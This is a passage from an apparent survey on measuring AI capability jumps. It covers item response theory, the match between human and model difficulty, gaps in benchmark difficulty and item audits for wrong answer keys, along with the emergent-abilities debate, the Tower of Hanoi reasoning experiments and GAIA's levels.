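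When every AI model has attempted every item, the simplest item response model adds almost nothing to failure rates for ordering items into tiers. It becomes useful when different AI models have attempted different items, and it puts the distances between items on the same scale as ability. Versions with discrimination or guessing parameters can also change the order, because they account for which AI models solved an item as well as how many did.

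Difficulty estimates based on model answers cannot rank items that every model fails. Any sufficiently high difficulty fits the data, so the estimate comes from the analyst's starting assumptions, and all such items receive about the same value. On the hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, where all 20 entries scored zero, the answers alone could not have shown which problems were closest to being solved. Ranking those problems has to rely on expert ratings and human results.

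### How well human labels match model difficulty

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave an influential early account of the mismatch in *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (*Nature*, 2024). They compared several generations of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on tasks whose difficulty for people they could estimate. Items that were easier for people were generally easier for the models too. But even the larger models that were further trained to follow instructions made some errors at every level of difficulty, however easy. They also gave plausible wrong answers where earlier models had often avoided the question. On an ideal Guttman scale, success on a hard item would guarantee success on easier ones, but it did not for these models.

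Later work with many more models confirms that the broad order usually holds. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) estimated the difficulty of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, from the answers of 140 models released between July 2023 and September 2025. Median difficulty generally rose with the human-assigned level from 1 to 5, both overall and within subjects. Level 1 in geometry and level 3 in intermediate algebra were exceptions. Qu and colleagues think these exceptions probably reflect a difference between what humans and models find difficult. They could also be due to chance, since 500 problems divided among seven subjects and five levels average about 14 per group.

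The spread of difficulties also grew with the level, so the label was less informative about individual problems at higher levels. A particular level 5 problem may well be easier for AI models than a particular level 3 problem, even though the median level 5 problem is harder.

RIDE shows how weak the match can be for individual items. Its 2,000 problems carry levels based on a standard from Art of Problem Solving (AoPS), which trains students for mathematics contests. When Li and colleagues averaged the accuracy of 35 models within each level, the rank correlation between level and accuracy was −0.52. A perfect match would give −1, since accuracy should fall as the level rises. The paper's figures are consistent with ten levels, which make 45 pairs. The higher level was harder for the models in 34 of these pairs and easier in 11. For individual problems, the correlation between level and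 estimated difficulty was only 0.34, so the level accounts for about 12% of the variation in the difficulty ranking.

This may understate the agreement between people and models. RIDE drew its problems from a deliberately difficult collection, and correlations shrink when easy problems are missing. The levels may also depend less on human judgment than they seem to, because RIDE describes methods in which language models assign ratings by the AoPS standard and suggests that the collection was rated this way. If so, some of the mismatch may come from the kind of rating errors that Wang and colleagues found. However, Wang and colleagues report a similar figure from a study by Park and colleagues that used established test data. Difficulties estimated from 65 language models' answers had a correlation of 0.35 with the calibrated difficulties.

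Models have become more reliable on easy items since the *Nature* paper, but their success can still depend on wording. Li and colleagues tested models on problems rewritten only on the surface, with the depth of reasoning unchanged. Accuracy fell from 80% to 69% on the easiest third of the scale, from 69% to 56% on the middle third and from 63% to 44% on the hardest. Their rewriting model was trained to make problems harder for AI, so ordinary rephrasing would probably lower accuracy less. On easier material, two of the best models of 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved all 40 problems in a high-school contest set, both in their original form and in a version with deeper changes. A perfect score on 40 items is still compatible with an error rate of about 7%.

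This evidence supports conclusions drawn from averages over many problems much better than those drawn from single successes. A model that solves half of a large top tier has probably done something harder than a model that solves half of the tier below. But if a model solves three top-tier problems and nothing else, those three may just be hard for people and easy for AI.

### A benchmark as a distribution over difficulty

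Even if every item is in the right tier, the items may be clustered at some difficulties and missing at others. To measure both problems, Sun and colleagues place every item on a scale from 0, the easiest in the benchmark, to 1, the hardest, and treat the benchmark as a distribution over that scale. A model's score is then the average of its solve rates at the points where the items lie.

Sun and colleagues measure mismatch as the average distance the items would have to move to match a target distribution. When no target is specified, they use an even spread, with n items at the midpoints of n equal intervals. For example, if a benchmark has four items at difficulties 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1, an even spread would put them at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The items would have to move 0.125, 0.275, 0.425 and 0.125, so the mismatch is the average of these distances, about 0.24.

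Sun and colleagues prove that a benchmark can distort the comparison of two models by at most the mismatch multiplied by the fastest rate at which the difference between the models changes with difficulty. Suppose the difference never changes by more than 5 percentage points over a tenth of the difficulty scale. MATH-500 has a mismatch of 0.164, so it could misstate one model's lead on an evenly spread test by up to 8.2 points. A lead larger than that could shrink but not reverse. Researchers rarely know how fast the difference changes, so the result is more useful for understanding how a benchmark can mislead than for correcting a particular leaderboard.

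An even spread of items across the difficulty scale is useful when nobody knows where on the scale one model leads another. If the lead averages 10 points over the whole scale, an even spread always records 10 points. Any other distribution could record less, because the lead might lie where it has few items. Sun and colleagues recommend the even spread only as a default. A company that wants an assistant for simple office tasks has good reason to use a test with mostly easy items.

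The second part of their analysis concerns the largest gap, the longest stretch of the difficulty scale with no items. They ask whether any statistical test could detect a gain confined to one range of difficulty. If the range is no wider than the largest gap, the gain could lie entirely inside the gap. The model's chance of success on every item would then be unchanged, and so would the distribution of its results. A test with a 5% rate of false alarms would detect this gain only 5% of the time, however often researchers repeated the benchmark. If the range is wider, it must contain at least one item, and enough attempts at that item will reveal the improvement.

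The table gives the results for five of the 25 benchmarks. The last column adds up the five largest gaps.

| Benchmark | Items | Mismatch | Largest gap | Five largest gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 165 | 0.084 | 0.051 | 0.218 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 0.148 | 0.165 | 0.423 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.164 | 0.058 | 0.175 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 4,241 | 0.178 | 0.045 | 0.175 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics contest) | 30 | 0.077 | 0.179 | 0.502 |

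Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a mismatch of 0.10 or more, and ScienceQA had the largest. More items do not guarantee a better spread. GAIA and HumanEval are almost the same size, but HumanEval's largest gap is three times as wide as GAIA's. AIME 2024's items are spaced fairly evenly overall, but five gaps take up half of its scale. Some gaps are unavoidable with 30 items, but even spacing would have left none wider than about 0.03.

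The theorem matters mainly for detecting improvements confined to a gap in difficulty, because its proof relies on an improvement that stops abruptly at the gap's edges. The logistic model behind the difficulty estimates rules out such improvements. In that model, a rise in general ability improves the chance of success on every item, including those on either side of the gap. If AIME 2024's items spanned six units of difficulty, its largest gap would be about one unit wide, while the chance of solving a typical item takes about six units of ability to climb from 5% to 95%, so most general improvements would show up on the neighbouring items.

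Both measures also depend on the scale. If researchers ranked the items and spaced the ranks evenly, every benchmark would have a mismatch of zero. Each benchmark's scale runs from its easiest item to its hardest, so a gap of 0.05 on GAIA may represent a different amount of ability from the same gap on AIME. The scale also doesn't show how much difficulty lies beyond the hardest item, where the benchmark can no longer measure the strongest models' ability.

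Sun and colleagues propose to fill the gaps with a procedure called BenchFill. It targets the middle of a gap and uses a language model to rewrite existing items of similar difficulty. A panel of models of known ability then attempts each new version, and their results determine its difficulty. The versions closest to the target serve as examples for the next round, for up to eight rounds. Another language model checks the answers throughout, and human experts review the final item before it enters the benchmark.

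BenchFill added three new items to each of eight benchmarks, which reduced the combined length of the three largest difficulty gaps in each by 21% to 39%. The average reduction was 33%, close to the 35% that perfectly placed items would have achieved and nearly twice the 18% from a simpler rewriting method with the same budget. The reported difficulties are very close to their targets partly because the procedure picks the closest of many candidates using noisy estimates, so a fresh set of attempts would probably put them further away. A rewritten item also tends to test much the same skill as its source, so BenchFill can add a missing difficulty to a benchmark more easily than a missing kind of task.

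### Statistical audits of individual items

A wrong answer key can make an easy item look extremely hard, because capable models give the correct answer and receive no credit. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use this pattern to find errors. Their version of the logistic model has four parameters for each item:

chance of a credited answer = floor + (ceiling − floor) × logistic(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

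The floor of an item's success rate allows for lucky guesses, and the ceiling is the chance that even an arbitrarily strong model's answer matches the answer key. On a hard but sound item, the success rate is low for weak models and climbs towards a ceiling near 1 for strong ones. If the key is wrong, the success rate may fall as ability rises.

To tell these patterns apart, Land and Bikel fit each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0. They flag the item if the second fit explains the answers better, because this means that stronger models are more likely to reject the answer key. In one flagged item, models had to choose the better of two answers about business etiquette in Japan. According to the key, the better answer was the one claiming that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings, rather than the one recommending formal titles and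 punctuality.

Land and Bikel applied the method to nearly 21,000 items from seven benchmarks, using results from 114 models, and flagged 874 items. Excluding items with no single best answer, 95% of the 200 with the strongest signal had wrong keys. Of all the flagged items, 81% had a wrong key or were ambiguous, compared with 3% of the rest. These figures treat GPT-5.4's judgement, which was based on assessments by several strong models, as correct. This check is not independent of the method, which also relies on strong models disagreeing with the key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models made almost no difference, but the others may share its mistakes.

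The audit can show when a tier's difficulty comes from its labels. RM-Bench tests whether models can pick the better of two answers, and in its hard tier the better answer is brief while the worse one is long and detailed. Among the general conversation items, the audit flagged 15% in the easy tier, 13% in the normal tier and 32% in the hard tier. Low scores on that hard tier may be due as much to the answer key as to the models. In a multiple-choice version of MATH, the audit flagged fewer than 1% of the items at each of the five levels.

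A flag is a reason to review an item, but only someone who reads the item can decide whether it is faulty. Weak models can guess at random while strong models all choose the same tempting wrong answer, which produces the same results as a wrong answer key. In the RM-Bench case, strong models might really be rating polished detail above accuracy.

The method also works least well for top tiers, where it is most needed. Its accuracy on the 100 strongest flags fell from 98% with all 114 models to 90% with 29 and 71% with seven, and a new, difficult tier may have only a handful of capable models. The fit excludes items that every model gets wrong, but Land and Bikel examine them separately because unanimous disagreement with the answer key is suspicious in itself.

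Flagged items can also help researchers assess jumps, because a model that reproduces wrong answers may have seen the key. Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged keys on preference tests, compared with 38% for similar models, though the developer's selection methods could also explain this. A sudden rise on a top tier would deserve much less trust if the new model's answers also matched the wrong keys.

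### Whether today's difficulty holds for the next generation

Difficulty tiers based on current models' results may not hold for future models. A new training method or tool could make one kind of hard item easy and leave another as hard as before, and the old tiers would then no longer be an accurate measure of the new models' ability. This is a serious objection to any claim that a future system has made a capability jump because it solved items that were hard for its predecessors.

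The order of difficulty can change even without a new method if items differ in discrimination. For example, one item might have difficulty 1 and discrimination 1, and another difficulty 1.5 and discrimination 3. A model of ability 0 solves the first 27% of the time and the second 1% of the time. A model of ability 3 solves the first 88% of the time and the second 99% of the time. The second item is much harder for the weak model but easier for the strong one, so a tier order based on weak models would be wrong for strong ones.

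Sun and colleagues found that the one-parameter model, which excludes such crossings, was the better choice for 21 of their 25 benchmarks. However, their criterion penalises extra parameters, and 12 AI models provide little information about each item's discrimination. Li and colleagues tested the statistical models on answers left out of the fit. The one-parameter version predicted these best, but the best two-parameter version came very close. These results reasonably support a single order of difficulty among the AI models tested, but they don't show whether that order will hold for the next generation.

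Both groups also checked whether their estimates were stable. Sun and colleagues removed each of the 12 models in turn and re-estimated the difficulties. The new estimates had an average correlation of at least 0.97 with the old ones on every benchmark, and the lowest single correlation was 0.91. Li and colleagues added five models to their 35, and the rank correlation between the old and new difficulties rounded to 1.00.

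These checks show only that no single model determines the result. When five models are added to 35, at least seven-eighths of the answers behind each estimate stay the same, so the order could hardly have changed much. The five were also not a new generation, and two of them scored below the original average. The choice of models still matters. When Li and colleagues used only the 11 models from the Qwen family, the correlation with the official levels fell from 0.34 to 0.28. They attribute the drop to the small number of models, but the similarity of models within one family may also have contributed.

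A better test would be to estimate difficulty from older models, fix those values, and check whether they predict which items newer models solve. The MATH-500 results would suit this well because the 140 models were released over more than two years. If the old difficulty order predicted the new results, there would be some reason to trust tiers based on models. Failures limited to certain kinds of items would show where the newer models had changed.

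One reply to the objection is to keep updating the estimates. Land and Bikel point out that a benchmark's maintainers can repeat the audit as stronger models arrive, using stored results for each item instead of rerunning the older models. Difficulty labels can be updated in the same way. An item on LongBench Pro labeled "extreme" based on the failures of five models could move to a lower tier once most newer models solve it.

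Updating difficulty estimates can partly hide jumps in capability. If a new system suddenly solves a whole class of hard items and its results are included in the estimates, those items will look easier than before, and the jump will look smaller. Researchers therefore need to judge a new system against difficulties fixed before its release, and use its results only to set difficulties for the next one.

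Another reply is to keep human measurements alongside the model estimates. The time a group of specialists needed for a task in 2024 does not change when a new model appears, so it can serve as a fixed reference for comparisons over many years. The weak correlations for individual problems show that it reveals little about any one item. But if a tier is the hardest for both humans and older models, and a new system solves much of it, the result is hard to explain by the choice of human solvers or the choice of older models alone.

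## Experiments that vary model size or task difficulty

A newly released model usually differs from its predecessor in size, training data, training method and tools, so researchers cannot tell from its scores which of these changes caused a jump. Experiments can separate them by comparing models of one family that differ mainly in size, or by making a single kind of task harder in measured steps. The size comparisons started a dispute over whether language models gain abilities suddenly, and much of that dispute was about how researchers score the answers.

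### The claim that abilities emerge

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. The paper plots the scores of five model families on eight tasks against training compute, measured in FLOPs (the individual calculations a computer performs). Scores stayed near random guessing over a wide range of compute and then rose well above it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models could do almost no two- and three-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOPs, at 13 billion parameters. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOPs or less did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

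Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. One of their cases also shows why failure at a given size is weak evidence of a permanent limit. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance on a test of word meanings, and its developers suspected that the model's design was the cause. Google's PaLM later succeeded with about eight times as much compute and no major design change.

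Rises that look sudden on a chart may still follow a steady trend. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025, updated 2026), cites an example from Ganguli and colleagues. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. On the logistic scale, ability rose by about 2.2 units in the first step and about 3.8 in the second. But the first step roughly doubled the model's size, while the second multiplied it by more than 13. Ability therefore grew by about 1.9 units per doubling before the apparent jump and by only 1.0 during it. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and a score of 1% is an unreliable starting point, but these figures give no sign that progress sped up.

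### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Wei and colleagues saw that scoring could hide gradual progress. If a model earns credit only when every character of a long answer is right, its answers can improve without raising its score. For six tasks they therefore also measured cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. They did not think scoring fully explained the sudden rises, because these also occurred on multiple-choice tests.

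In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) tested the effect of the scoring rule. They collected answers to multiplication and addition problems from four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and scored the same answers in two ways. Accuracy gave credit only for a completely correct number. Token edit distance counted the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct the answer. On the longer answers, accuracy rose sharply with model size while edit distance improved smoothly, so the sharp rise came from the scoring rule.

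The reason is the same as for tasks with many steps, except that the model must get every digit right instead of every step. Suppose a model's chance of getting each digit of a five-digit answer right rises from 50% to 70%, and then to 90%. Each improvement removes an average of one wrong digit per answer, but the second raises the accuracy score by about three times as many points as the first.

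Multiple-choice scoring can also make gradual progress look sudden. A model gets no credit for a question until it gives the correct option the highest probability, and then it gets full credit, even if that probability has been rising steadily. A Brier score avoids this by measuring how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues found that sudden rises in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared when they used Brier scores, although Berti and colleagues note that this finding covered only three tasks.

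"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also reported that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and ordinary multiple-choice scoring. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results use those rules. The paper's most convincing evidence may be an experiment that produced a jump deliberately. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to compress and rebuild small images, and the average error fell smoothly with size. When they counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a cutoff, a sudden "ability" appeared.

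When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, they found that even the smallest models scored above chance. These models had appeared to score zero because the tests had too few questions. The same error can occur in a benchmark's hardest tier if it has few questions.

Berti and colleagues object that a smoother score isn't necessarily a better one. If the correct sum is 9724 and a model writes 2724, the edit distance counts one mistake, but the answer is wrong by 7,000. Someone who needs correct sums would rightly care more about accuracy. Berti and colleagues also note that the plots with extra test data use a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from below 10% to nearly 100% looks modest. The rise in score is real and may matter a great deal to users, but the experiment undermines the further claim that something in the model changed abruptly. Schaeffer and colleagues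 stressed that they had explained some claimed cases but had not shown that emergent abilities are impossible.

Scores that give partial credit can also change abruptly. Berti and colleagues cite a sudden improvement in French-to-English translation as evidence of emergence under a continuous score. The score was BLEU, which compares the word sequences in a translation with those in a reference. Schaeffer and colleagues found in simulations that BLEU drops steeply when the error rate per token rises slightly, so this example is weak evidence against their argument.

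### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Better evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), in which Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested copies saved during training on twelve tasks. On MMLU and several other tasks, scores stayed near chance until the loss on the training text fell below a certain value, then rose quickly. On MMLU and a similar Chinese test, the rise remained when they switched to a Brier score or to the probability of the correct option. Models of different sizes performed similarly at the same loss, so they defined emergent abilities by loss instead of size. Because loss usually falls predictably with compute, such a threshold could make it easier to predict when a jump will happen, though the jump would be just as sudden.

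Models with similar loss can still differ in their benchmark scores. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025), who continued training a Llama 2 model in Basque, once on Basque text alone and once with 20% English added. The two versions predicted new Basque text almost equally well. But the version with English gained eight points on Basque multiple-choice tests between training steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the Basque-only version never made a similar gain. Training without English had largely destroyed its ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. This held back its scores across many subjects but barely affected its loss on Basque text.

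Gu and colleagues (2025), also covered in the survey by Berti and colleagues, found sudden changes in the loss itself. They trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. If the biographies made up too small a share, a model learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Above a critical share, or a critical model size, it began to learn them. Gu and colleagues' explanation is that a model has limited capacity and stores whatever reduces its total loss most for the space it takes up, so it stores the biographies only once it has enough room or they are common enough. Total loss can therefore fall smoothly while the model learns a small part of the material all at once.

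Random differences between training runs can also make gradual progress look like a jump. According to Berti and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small models at each size on counting and addition, varying only the random seed, which determines things like a model's starting values. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the runs split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The share of successful runs rose smoothly with size, but a researcher who trained one model per size could see either a leap or a steady climb. Zhao and colleagues found similar groups on MMLU after partly resetting two existing models and training 80 versions of each, and the groups remained when they used a continuous score. Catastrophe theory lists such a gap between groups as a sign of a discontinuity, though partly resetting a finished model is not the same as training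 one from the start.

Sun and Wang (2025) examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. Berti and colleagues report that the study found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But the models came from many families. If one family improves suddenly at 7 billion parameters and another at 30 billion, the average over many families will rise gradually, so this result is weak evidence about what happens within a single family.

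*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports discontinuous behaviour in continuous measurements taken inside small models. Scoring rules clearly produced some of the jumps that Wei and colleagues plotted, but the experiments on loss and random seeds make it unlikely that they produced all of them.

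These curves cannot show whether a model has gained a new kind of ability. Krakauer and colleagues would require evidence of a new mechanism inside the model, and Berti and colleagues adopt this argument in their survey. The survey gives a possible example from Yang and colleagues (2025), who studied how models complete abstract patterns. In models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they found components that represent the pattern separately from the particular words. Four older GPT-2 models, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, lacked robust versions of these components and did poorly on the task. The older models also had different training data, so size may not fully explain the difference.

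### Questions split by difficulty

Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, studied how performance on easy and hard questions changes while the overall score stays flat. They tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, sorted the questions into ten equal groups by difficulty, and plotted each group's results against training compute. They repeated this on five other tests with reported emergent abilities, including arithmetic and questions in Persian.

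For each question, they rescale the model's probabilities for the offered options so that they add up to 1, and then compute:

score = −(1 − probability of the correct option)²

A perfect answer scores 0, and complete confidence in a wrong option scores −1. A model that gives each of four options 25% scores −0.56. Wu and Lo call this measure the Target-Conditioned Brier Score. Unlike the usual Brier score, it doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

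On the easiest questions, performance rose with compute, then fell, then rose steadily. On the hardest, it fell and then rose. These opposite movements roughly cancelled, so the average stayed flat until performance on the easy questions began to rise again. From that point both groups improved and the overall score climbed quickly. On MMLU, this climb began at about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs.

Wu and Lo suggest that medium-sized models do worse on easy questions because they overfit, meaning they learn accidental details of their training data. On hard questions, they may choose a tempting wrong answer that smaller models don't detect. One physics question asks where heat "doesn't flow from" according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave the correct option an average of 18%, and gave 29% to the option that would be correct without the negation. But they also gave 29% to another wrong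 option, which ignoring the negation wouldn't explain, so the example only weakly supports the theory.

In the logistic model, greater ability can never lower the score on any tier. If scores really do fall on one tier while rising on another, a single ability cannot describe these models.

#### Selection as a possible cause

A weakness in Wu and Lo's design may produce part of the pattern. They define a question's difficulty by the average score of all the models below the point where the overall score starts to rise sharply, then plot the early trend for those same models. A question can therefore count as easy because several small models happened to guess it correctly.

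Suppose ten models know nothing and guess independently among four options. If we sort the questions by how many of the ten got them right, the models will average about 50% on the easiest tenth and 4% on the hardest tenth. An eleventh model that also guesses will score about 25% on both. It will seem worse than the first ten on easy questions and better on hard ones, although no model knows more than any other.

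Changes in confidence could explain the rest of the curve. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options scores −0.56 on every question, so its average is the same on easy and hard questions. If it puts 70% on one option and 10% on each of the others, it scores −0.09 when that option is right and −0.81 when it is wrong. As models go from even guesses to confident ones, their scores will rise on the questions sorted as easy and fall on those sorted as hard. If slightly larger models then become less confident, or guess differently from the rest, scores in both groups will move back towards the middle, and both will rise once models know more of the answers.

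Wu and Lo's own examples fit this account. They report the probabilities that three Pythia models, all trained on the same data, assigned to the answer options for six questions from the easiest group and six from the hardest. The model with 160 million parameters gave its top option between 43% and 82% on all 12 questions, while the model with a billion parameters never gave an option more than 37%. On a question about what people make from cacao seeds, the probability of "chocolate" was 37% for the smallest model, 71% for the middle one and 32% for the largest. These shifts look more like changes in confidence than gains and losses of knowledge, although Wu and Lo chose the examples to illustrate their pattern.

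The groups also contain questions that a person would sort differently. For example, the easiest group includes a question about the share of Americans who supported the Social Security Act in 1935, while the hardest includes one about how many of 35 problems a student can miss and still score 80%. This could be because the sorting partly reflects lucky and unlucky guesses.

Some of the paper's results are evidence that selection is not the whole explanation. Wu and Lo sorted three other tests in the same way, including the science test ARC, on which models improve steadily with size. Scores improved in most groups on those tests, so the sorting does not always create opposite trends. This is only a partial check, because small models already score above chance on those tests. The sorting therefore reflects more real difficulty and less luck than it does on MMLU, where small models score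 near chance.

The pattern also depends on the score. When Wu and Lo did not rescale the probabilities to the offered options, the early declines disappeared on the arithmetic and Persian tests. When they used accuracy both to sort the questions by difficulty and to plot the results, scores on the easy questions still rose, fell and rose again, but scores on the hard ones mostly fell and then stayed flat, close to zero for the very hardest. Tempting wrong answers and selection would each push accuracy below the level of guessing.

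A direct test would sort the questions by difficulty using one set of small models and plot the results of another set, preferably from different families. Lucky guesses would not carry over to the second set, but wrong answers that most small models tend to choose would. Wu and Lo's robustness checks vary the number of groups, the fitted curves and the compute cutoff, but none uses separate models for sorting and plotting. Berti and colleagues criticise the paper for focusing on multiple choice and for determining difficulty levels and thresholds in hindsight, but do not mention selection.

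#### Forecasting the rise

Wu and Lo use the opposite trends to predict the rise in accuracy from smaller models alone, in a method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It divides the questions into three groups by difficulty and fits one curve to the easy group and another to the hard group. It then extends both curves to larger models and averages them to forecast the score on the whole test. It converts this score into accuracy using the relationship between the two measures among the smaller models. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise, while the usual method of fitting an S-shaped curve to overall accuracy did not. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve did reasonably well but missed the acceleration.

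The forecasts are less impressive than they look, because Wu and Lo used the full results, including those of the larger models, to find where the rise starts and decide which models to leave out. A forecaster would not know this point in advance. They also chose the curves to suit the pattern they had observed. For hard questions they used a parabola, and a parabola that opens upwards has to rise eventually. More flexible curves forecast badly. Selection is a smaller worry here, because the larger models were not used in the sorting and the forecast can be checked directly against their results.

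### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

Tests of school or university subjects give researchers little control over difficulty. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had this problem in *The Illusion of Thinking* when they compared reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, with ordinary versions of the same or similar models. When allowed the same amount of text, the two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500. The reasoning models had an advantage on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest and a larger one on AIME 2025. The advantage may have grown because the newer contest demanded more reasoning, or because fewer of its problems had leaked into the training data. People had done better on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, which makes greater difficulty a less obvious explanation.

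Shojaee and colleagues therefore used four puzzles that they could enlarge without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum number of moves. The other puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river while following rules about who may be left together. A program checked every move. The researchers analysed 25 attempts per model at each size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens for the main models.

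Shojaee and colleagues found three ranges of difficulty. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models were ahead. On the largest, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. As puzzles neared the size where this happened, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though most had plenty of their token budget left. The researchers took this as a sign of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

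A steep fall in success over a few puzzle sizes does not by itself show such a limit, because a constant error rate per move can also cause such a fall when each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, which need 255 moves, and almost none with nine, which need 511. If every move had the same independent risk of error, a model that solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles would solve about 3% of the nine-disk puzzles, and would fail 25 attempts in a row at nine disks more than 40% of the time.

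Other results are harder to explain by occasional slips. When Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1 to always choose its most likely next token, which removes randomness from its answers, it failed the Tower of Hanoi from eight disks onwards. When they put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, success broke down at about the same size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve, whereas a fixed risk of error per move would not depend on the number of disks.

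The results also show that step counts are a poor way to compare the difficulty of different tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen few examples of large river puzzles because they are rare on the web. GAIA's levels rely partly on step counts across very different tasks, so they could be misleading about difficulty in the same way.

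*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the results reflected the experiment's design. The river puzzles included unsolvable cases, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and the program marked every answer to them as a failure. Long Tower of Hanoi solutions also risked exceeding the output limit of 64,000 tokens, which is enough for 12 disks but not 13 at about ten tokens per move. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded.

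In response, Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper to drop the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The main result remained because the models began to fail at seven or eight disks and at three river pairs, well within the limits. Lawsen accepts that the failures came before the token limit and attributes them to the models stopping too early. This fits the shorter chains of thought, but it doesn't explain an illegal move early in a solution.

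The program test shows that a model can produce a well-known method, while the original test measures whether it can carry out hundreds of steps without a mistake. Whether the large puzzles count as solved therefore depends on the tools and the form of answer that the test allows. Lawsen admits running too few trials for a firm conclusion. The puzzle sizes at which models collapsed come from systems released by early 2025, so they do not establish eight disks as a limit on AI systems in general.

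### How far the results apply to released models

These experiments can isolate causes because they change one thing at a time. Schaeffer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and changed the scoring, and Zhao and colleagues kept the model's size fixed and changed the random seed. A leaderboard usually has one score for each finished model, so if a new model does much better on the top tier, readers cannot tell whether partial credit would have made the improvement look gradual, or whether another training run of the same model would have failed.

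Giving credit only for complete answers has an arithmetic effect on scores that applies to any model, but the size at which an ability appears in one set of models may not hold for others. Wei and colleagues warned that better data or training could make an ability appear at a smaller size, and their own list includes an example. DeepMind's Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do well on MMLU, while its successor Chinchilla did well with 70 billion and the same amount of compute. In another case, training models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks and helped only at 68 billion. Other researchers soon got the same benefit in smaller models of a different design.

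Differences in training method are a greater problem for comparisons between tiers. The puzzle experiments suggest that training a model to reason helps most in the middle of the difficulty range and helps little or not at all on the easiest and hardest puzzles. A new reasoning model may therefore beat the prediction from its lower-tier scores because the higher tier falls in the middle of that range. Researchers can check this by running the same model with its reasoning switched off, as Shojaee and colleagues did with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, provided that both versions can generate the same amount of text.

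## GAIA's three levels since 2023

GAIA has 146 questions at level 1, 245 at level 2 and 75 at level 3. Each has one short answer that a program can check. Mialon and colleagues, who created the benchmark, expected success on level 3 to mark a jump in capability. They report that 355 of the 466 questions require browsing the web, 154 running code, 138 handling images, sound or video, and 129 reading files such as spreadsheets.

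### One question from each level

Level 1 questions take at most five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and combine several tools. Level 3 questions are open-ended, and the paper describes them as being for "a near perfect general assistant".

The level 1 example is the question about enrolment in a clinical trial. The person who wrote it used a search engine to find the US National Institutes of Health website, searched the site for the trial, checked the dates and read off the number, 90. This took one tool, eight minutes and eight steps, which is three steps more than the rule allows.

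In one level 2 question, the system receives a photograph of a pint of ice cream and must say how many percentage points its butterfat content is above or below the US federal standard, as Wikipedia reported it in 2020. The system has to get the fat content from the photograph, convert it to a percentage, find the standard in an old version of the Wikipedia page, and subtract. The answer is +4.6.

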